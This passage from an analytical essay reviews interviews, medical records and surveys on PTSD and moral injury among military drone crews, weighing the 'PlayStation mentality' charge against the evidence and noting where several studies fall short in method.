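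Campo thinks responsibility for a strike matters more than the view of it. One pilot told him that young intelligence staff, who watch strikes on larger screens but do not fire, got so excited at the killing that they had to be told to calm down. The PlayStation charge might fit some of them better than it fits the crews. But Campo also heard of intelligence staff who had been badly affected, so not being responsible for the strikes did not protect everyone.

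The crews' strong reactions to danger and mistakes could also mean more than one thing. In *Distance in War*, Campo stresses how much crews cared about American soldiers they had never met. This shows that they were engaged with the war but, as in Captain Andy's story, doesn't prove that they cared about Afghans or Iraqis. Distress over unintended casualties is better evidence that they did, though crews might also have feared an investigation or been ashamed of poor work. One person was close to tears on realising what the crew had "almost" done, which sounds like more than worry about a career.

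### Other interviewers

Peter Lee, a British academic and former Royal Air Force chaplain, came to a conclusion closer to Chapa's. For his book *Reaper Force* (2018), he interviewed British pilots, sensor operators, mission intelligence coordinators and some of their partners, and watched crews during live operations. He describes crews as further from the target than fighter pilots but emotionally closer to what happens there. Partners can report changes that crew members miss or hide, and watching operations meant Lee did not have to rely only on what crews remembered. But his method produced detailed accounts of individuals, not rates that can be compared with Campo's.

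Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer who commanded a drone unit, used interviews and a questionnaire for *On Killing Remotely* (2021). He too found that killing from a distance could affect crews deeply. A questionnaire can reach more people than one interviewer, but the people who choose to answer may be those with the most to say.

In a 2017 essay, Dave Blair, an Air Force officer who has flown drones, and Karen House use the term "cognitive combat intimacy" for the attachment some crews form to what they see when they watch violence closely and in high resolution. This is almost exactly what Campo's interviewees said they had not felt. The essay makes an argument about how such attachment arises and how to prevent trauma, but it does not show how many crew members feel it. Both accounts could be true if the attachment is uncommon, or if people recognise it only when someone describes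 it in other words.

Campo, Phelps and Blair were all officers studying a community they knew from the inside. This gave them access, and they understood the work well enough to ask about particular strikes. Their background may also have made crews more candid. Two crew members told Campo that they had avoided killing and had hidden this from their commanders, and another told him, "Killing doesn't bother me…I wish I could shoot more."

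But Campo was a lieutenant colonel, many of his interviewees were enlisted, and their squadron leaders knew he was coming. Crews had also heard the video-game comparison many times and resented it, so their unanimous denial was partly a reply to an insult. Someone who had become callous without noticing would also have sincerely denied being callous.

Campo could not interview some of those who had left flying after severe trauma. A psychologist at Creech, the Nevada base from which many drone crews work, said fewer than ten people had been removed for combat-related trauma in four years across the Air Force's main combat command. That count would not include people who left without giving the real reason. Campo also did not interview fighter pilots or snipers in the same way. He therefore accepts that distance may have weakened drone crews' reactions to killing, and claims only that it has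 not eliminated them.

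## What medical records and questionnaires show

In his 2017 article, Chapa recalled a Reaper pilot who had spent about an hour answering cadets' questions at the Air Force Academy. The pilot asked him, "Why does everyone want to ask me about PTSD?" Chapa wrote that drone pilots do suffer from PTSD, "at similar rates as airmen that operate other major weapons systems", but he gave no source. In his 2022 book he claimed that PTSD is rarer among crews than films suggest, and that moral injury needs more study.

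The claim that drone pilots develop PTSD more often than fighter pilots needs different evidence from the claim that PTSD is common among drone pilots. Drone pilots could be twice as likely as fighter pilots to develop the disorder, and it could still be rare in both groups.

### Diagnoses

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber published the first comparison based on medical records, in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013). Between October 2003 and December 2011, they followed 709 Air Force drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted twelve outcomes, some of which were diagnoses, such as depression and PTSD, and others reasons for counselling, such as trouble with a partner.

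The drone pilots had 25.0 outcomes for every 1,000 years of service, against 15.9 for the other pilots, or about 1.6 times the rate. But they had also served longer and deployed more often, and 27 percent of them already had a mental health problem on record, compared with 16 percent of the others. When Otto and Webber adjusted for these differences and for age, the ratio fell to 1.1. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 1.5, so the true rate could have been anywhere from slightly lower than the other pilots' to 50 percent higher.

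The PTSD comparison rests on three drone pilots and twenty other pilots. The adjusted ratio was 0.6, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.2. This fits Chapa's claim of similar rates, but it would also fit drone pilots having twice the rate of other pilots or a fifth of it.

The two groups also overlapped in experience. Only 82 of the drone pilots had never deployed, and most of the rest had previously deployed as pilots of crewed aircraft. Otto and Webber counted anyone who qualified for both groups as a drone pilot, which they acknowledge could hide a real difference. They did not study sensor operators.

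*Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a research review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, discusses a later study of Air Force records that ran to June 2019 and included 6,793 crew members who were not pilots. After adjustment, drone pilots had a 56 percent lower rate of mental and behavioural problems than people in other Air Force jobs, and pilots of crewed aircraft had a 69 percent lower rate. The rate for drone pilots was therefore about 1.4 times that for other pilots. Part of that gap may come from how the study classified people. It counted anyone who had ever been a drone pilot as one throughout, so it could have attributed problems from earlier jobs to drone flying.

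The other crew members, mainly sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators, had about the same overall rate of problems as the rest of the Air Force, but their rate of PTSD diagnoses was 32 percent higher. This does not contradict Chapa's 2017 claim, which was about pilots, but his broader picture of healthy crews fits pilots better than it fits other crew members.

The Army's enlisted drone operators seem to do better. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, compared 2,856 of them with the rest of the Army's enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014. After adjustment, the operators were 34 percent less likely to receive a PTSD diagnosis. But the comparison group included infantry, and much of the operators' work was reconnaissance, so the study doesn't show how Reaper crews compare with other aircrew.

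Nelson and colleagues suggest several explanations for the low rates of PTSD. One is the PlayStation mentality, in which repeated exposure through a screen dulls emotion, which should lead to less PTSD. They have no direct evidence for this, and they also mention that the Army may select resilient people or that operators may play down their symptoms. The low rates support Chapa's claim that the work has not ravaged crews, but they are awkward evidence for him because a callous crew would have low rates too.

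### What the records miss

A medical record contains only what a patient tells a doctor, and pilots have good reason to say little. In the period that Otto and Webber studied, the Air Force immediately grounded any pilot with a mental health diagnosis. The pilot typically had to go six months to a year without symptoms or medication before applying to fly again, and could lose flight pay and a chance of promotion. Drone crews may also worry about their security clearances.

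The career penalties for a diagnosis cast more doubt on the low rates among pilots than on the comparison between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, because both groups face them. Counselling offers a partial check, since it did not carry the same penalties. If drone pilots had been hiding more problems than other pilots, they might have received counselling more often, but the adjusted rates were the same. Some pilots may have avoided both diagnosis and counselling.

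Some people do not realise that they could have PTSD. Norrholm and colleagues describe a woman they call Jane, who spent six years at an Air Force base investigating possible drone errors and repeatedly watched footage of collisions and unintended deaths. She had nightmares in which she was present at these events. When a therapist told her that she had significant symptoms of PTSD, she replied, "I just watched videos. I can't have PTSD." The current American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, allows for trauma through a screen if the exposure is part of someone's job.

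Norrholm and colleagues also note that service members are often reluctant to report such problems until they have left the military. The Air Force studies stopped following people at that point, so they would have missed anyone who waited.

### Symptoms

Anonymous questionnaires avoid some of these problems. Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, has led most of the surveys of drone crews. His team used a checklist that asks people to rate seventeen symptoms over the past month from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A total of 50 or more out of 85 counts as a high risk of PTSD. The team also checked whether people met the older DSM-IV symptom criteria, which required at least one kind of intrusive memory or reaction, three of avoidance or numbing, and two of heightened arousal.

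| Survey | People | Standard | Share who met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 670 crew members | Score of 50 or more | 5% |
| 2012 | 1,094 crew members | Score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| Published 2014 | 1,084 crew members | DSM-IV symptom pattern | 4.3% |
| Published 2019 | 715 who had witnessed a traumatic event | DSM-5 symptom criteria | 6.15% |

The second and third rows almost certainly describe the same survey. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reported that seventeen people scored at least 50. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) included the same seventeen, plus thirty people with lower scores who still had the full pattern of symptoms. A writer can therefore correctly quote either 1.6 percent or 4.3 percent, depending on whether they want a low figure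 or a higher one.

Chappelle's team thought that new psychologists in the squadrons and better schedules might have contributed to the fall from 5 percent in 2010 to 1.6 percent in 2012. But the first survey was on paper and the second was online, and the respondents had also changed. In 2010, 64 percent had been in their posts for more than two years, compared with 42 percent in 2012. Longer service was associated with more symptoms, so some of the improvement may reflect a newer workforce.

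The 2019 figure is higher partly because *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) used a newer definition of PTSD and covered only people who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. The higher figure does not show that PTSD was becoming more common.

None of these figures is a rate of diagnosed PTSD. A diagnosis also requires a clinician to establish that a traumatic event occurred and that the symptoms cause serious distress or disrupt ordinary life. Crew members who completed the checklist in the 2014 papers answered about a "stressful military experience" but were not asked which one, and a quarter of them had been in combat before they joined drone units. About half of those invited did not answer, so the figures are too low if troubled people were less likely to take part and too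 high if they were more likely to.

A British study, *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, also used questionnaires. According to Norrholm and colleagues, none of its 40 crew members had probable PTSD, though 30 percent had some symptoms. The sample is too small to be very reassuring, since a group of 40 would contain no cases about one time in eight even if the true rate were 5 percent.

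The rates for drone crews are at or near the bottom of the range for American troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, where most estimates fall between 4 and 18 percent. Chappelle's team also pointed out that 4.3 percent is less than the 8.7 percent of Americans expected to have PTSD at some time in their lives, but the crews were reporting symptoms from a single month. A fairer comparison is with the 3.5 percent of American adults who have the disorder in a given year, and by that standard the crews do not look unusually healthy.

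Testing Chapa's claim requires comparing drone crews with other aircrew, and the surveys are of little help. *Drone Personnel* (2017) cites Chappelle's early work as finding a high risk of PTSD in 5 percent of drone pilots but only 1 percent of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. That difference would be strong evidence against Chapa, but Chappelle and colleagues, looking back on the 2010 survey, describe the comparison group as noncombatant airmen at the same base and give their rate as 2 percent. The 1 percent figure is therefore too uncertain to be more than weak evidence.

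His claim about films is better supported, because more than nine in ten crew members do not report the symptoms of PTSD, whichever standard we use. Yet the 2012 response rate implies a workforce of about 2,200, and if everyone had answered as the respondents did, about 95 would have had the full pattern of symptoms.

### Killing and the working week

In 2012, Chappelle and colleagues asked crew members to name their main sources of stress at work. They named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, and nobody listed combat among the top stressors. People who worked more than 50 hours a week had about four times the odds of a high PTSD score, but this estimate is imprecise because only seventeen people had high scores (confidence interval 1.4 to 11.2).

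Complaints about shifts and long hours don't show that killing does little harm. People naturally complain about a bad shift pattern because it affects them every week, but a single strike may trouble someone for years without coming to mind as a source of stress at work. The effects of long hours are also hard to separate from those of combat, because a crew member who works longer probably sees more combat.

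The symptoms are ambiguous. Nearly a third of the people who did not meet the PTSD pattern had moderate or worse trouble sleeping, which is unsurprising because many crews changed shifts every month or two. Tiredness could also explain irritability and poor concentration. It is less likely to explain repeated, disturbing memories of a military experience, which 66 percent of those with the full pattern reported, compared with under 7 percent of everyone else.

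The 2019 survey is more useful here because Chappelle and colleagues asked about particular events. They found that people were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they worked at least 51 hours a week or had witnessed more events in which bystanders were killed.

Chappelle's team had already interviewed 74 crew members about their reactions to weapon strikes, in a study published in 2018. Those who had seen civilian casualties were 1.9 times as likely to react negatively. Familiarity with the target made no clear difference, and neither did high-definition video, which agrees with what Campo's interviewees told him. Property damage raised the risk almost exactly as much as civilian casualties did, so some of the distress may have been about a strike going wrong, whether or not anyone innocent had died.

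The daily move between war and home is harder to assess. Duque, in *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*, compares shifts to "mini-deployments" that end with a drive home and leave little time to recover. Crews named combining war with family duties as a leading source of stress in 2010, but it was no longer among the leading sources in 2012. IMEG's *The Hazards, Risks and Adverse Health Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by medical advisers to the British government, points out the benefits of not having to deploy or be separated from family. The American surveys covered only crews based in the United States, so they cannot show whether the same people would have fared better or worse living at a base overseas.

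### Moral injury

None of the seventeen questions on the PTSD checklist is about guilt or shame. A crew member who felt both every day could get a low score, so PTSD figures are a poor measure of moral injury.

Norrholm and colleagues describe a Reaper sensor operator, whom they call Tom, with symptoms of both PTSD and moral injury. He had watched a man for several weeks before guiding a missile into the man's farmhouse. A wounded person ran out of the ruins carrying a small child who was not moving. The child haunted Tom more than the man he had watched. He had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, blamed himself, and avoided birthday parties. A clinical interview confirmed that he had PTSD.

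In August 2026 the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine presented a study of moral injury in active-duty drone personnel. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, asked how often people had experienced sixteen kinds of remote combat event, involving, for example, enemy forces, friendly forces, noncombatants, or a feeling of responsibility. They also asked how well colleagues and leaders supported them. Their questionnaire on moral injury covered witnessing wrongdoing, doing wrong oneself, and betrayal.

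About 370 people gave usable answers. Combat events were about twice as strongly related to moral injury as social support was. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility had the strongest relationship, especially with the witnessing facet of moral injury. Support, particularly from leaders, was mainly related to feeling less betrayed.

"Twice as strongly" compares how much of the variation in people's scores each factor explains. It does not mean that combat events doubled anyone's risk, and both effects could be small.

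The team's outcome measure, the Moral Injury Events Scale, includes questions about whether people have been through events that violated their morals, as well as whether those events harmed them. Someone who has watched civilians die is likely to report having witnessed something wrong, so the link between the two answers is partly built into the questions and may be weak evidence of lasting damage.

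Colon Rivera and colleagues ran 128 analyses, one for each combination of the sixteen kinds of event, two sources of support and four moral injury scores, including the overall score. By chance alone, about six should have been statistically significant for any given effect. When the team tested whether support changed the effect of combat events, they found two to three times that many. However, the same people supplied all the answers and the scores overlapped, so one fluke could appear in several analyses. The pattern was also inconsistent, with support seeming to protect people in some analyses but not in others.

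The presentation overstates the evidence when it calls combat exposure a "powerful driver" of moral injury. If people answered all the questions at one time, as seems likely, the study cannot show which came first. A person who already feels guilty may remember more disturbing events, and one who feels betrayed may rate the same leaders as less supportive. The team also suggests that those with the worst experiences may have left the Air Force before the survey, in which case the study would understate the harm.

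The presentation gives no rate of moral injury and no comparison with other aircrew, so it cannot show whether moral injury is common among drone crews or more common than PTSD. Congress ordered a separate mental health study in the 2026 defense authorization act, but it is unclear whether its findings have been reported.

The 2026 findings are more informative about the PlayStation charge, even though the scale does not separate events from harm. People can report something as a violation of their morals only if they think it was wrong, and these reports were most strongly associated with events involving noncombatants or personal responsibility.
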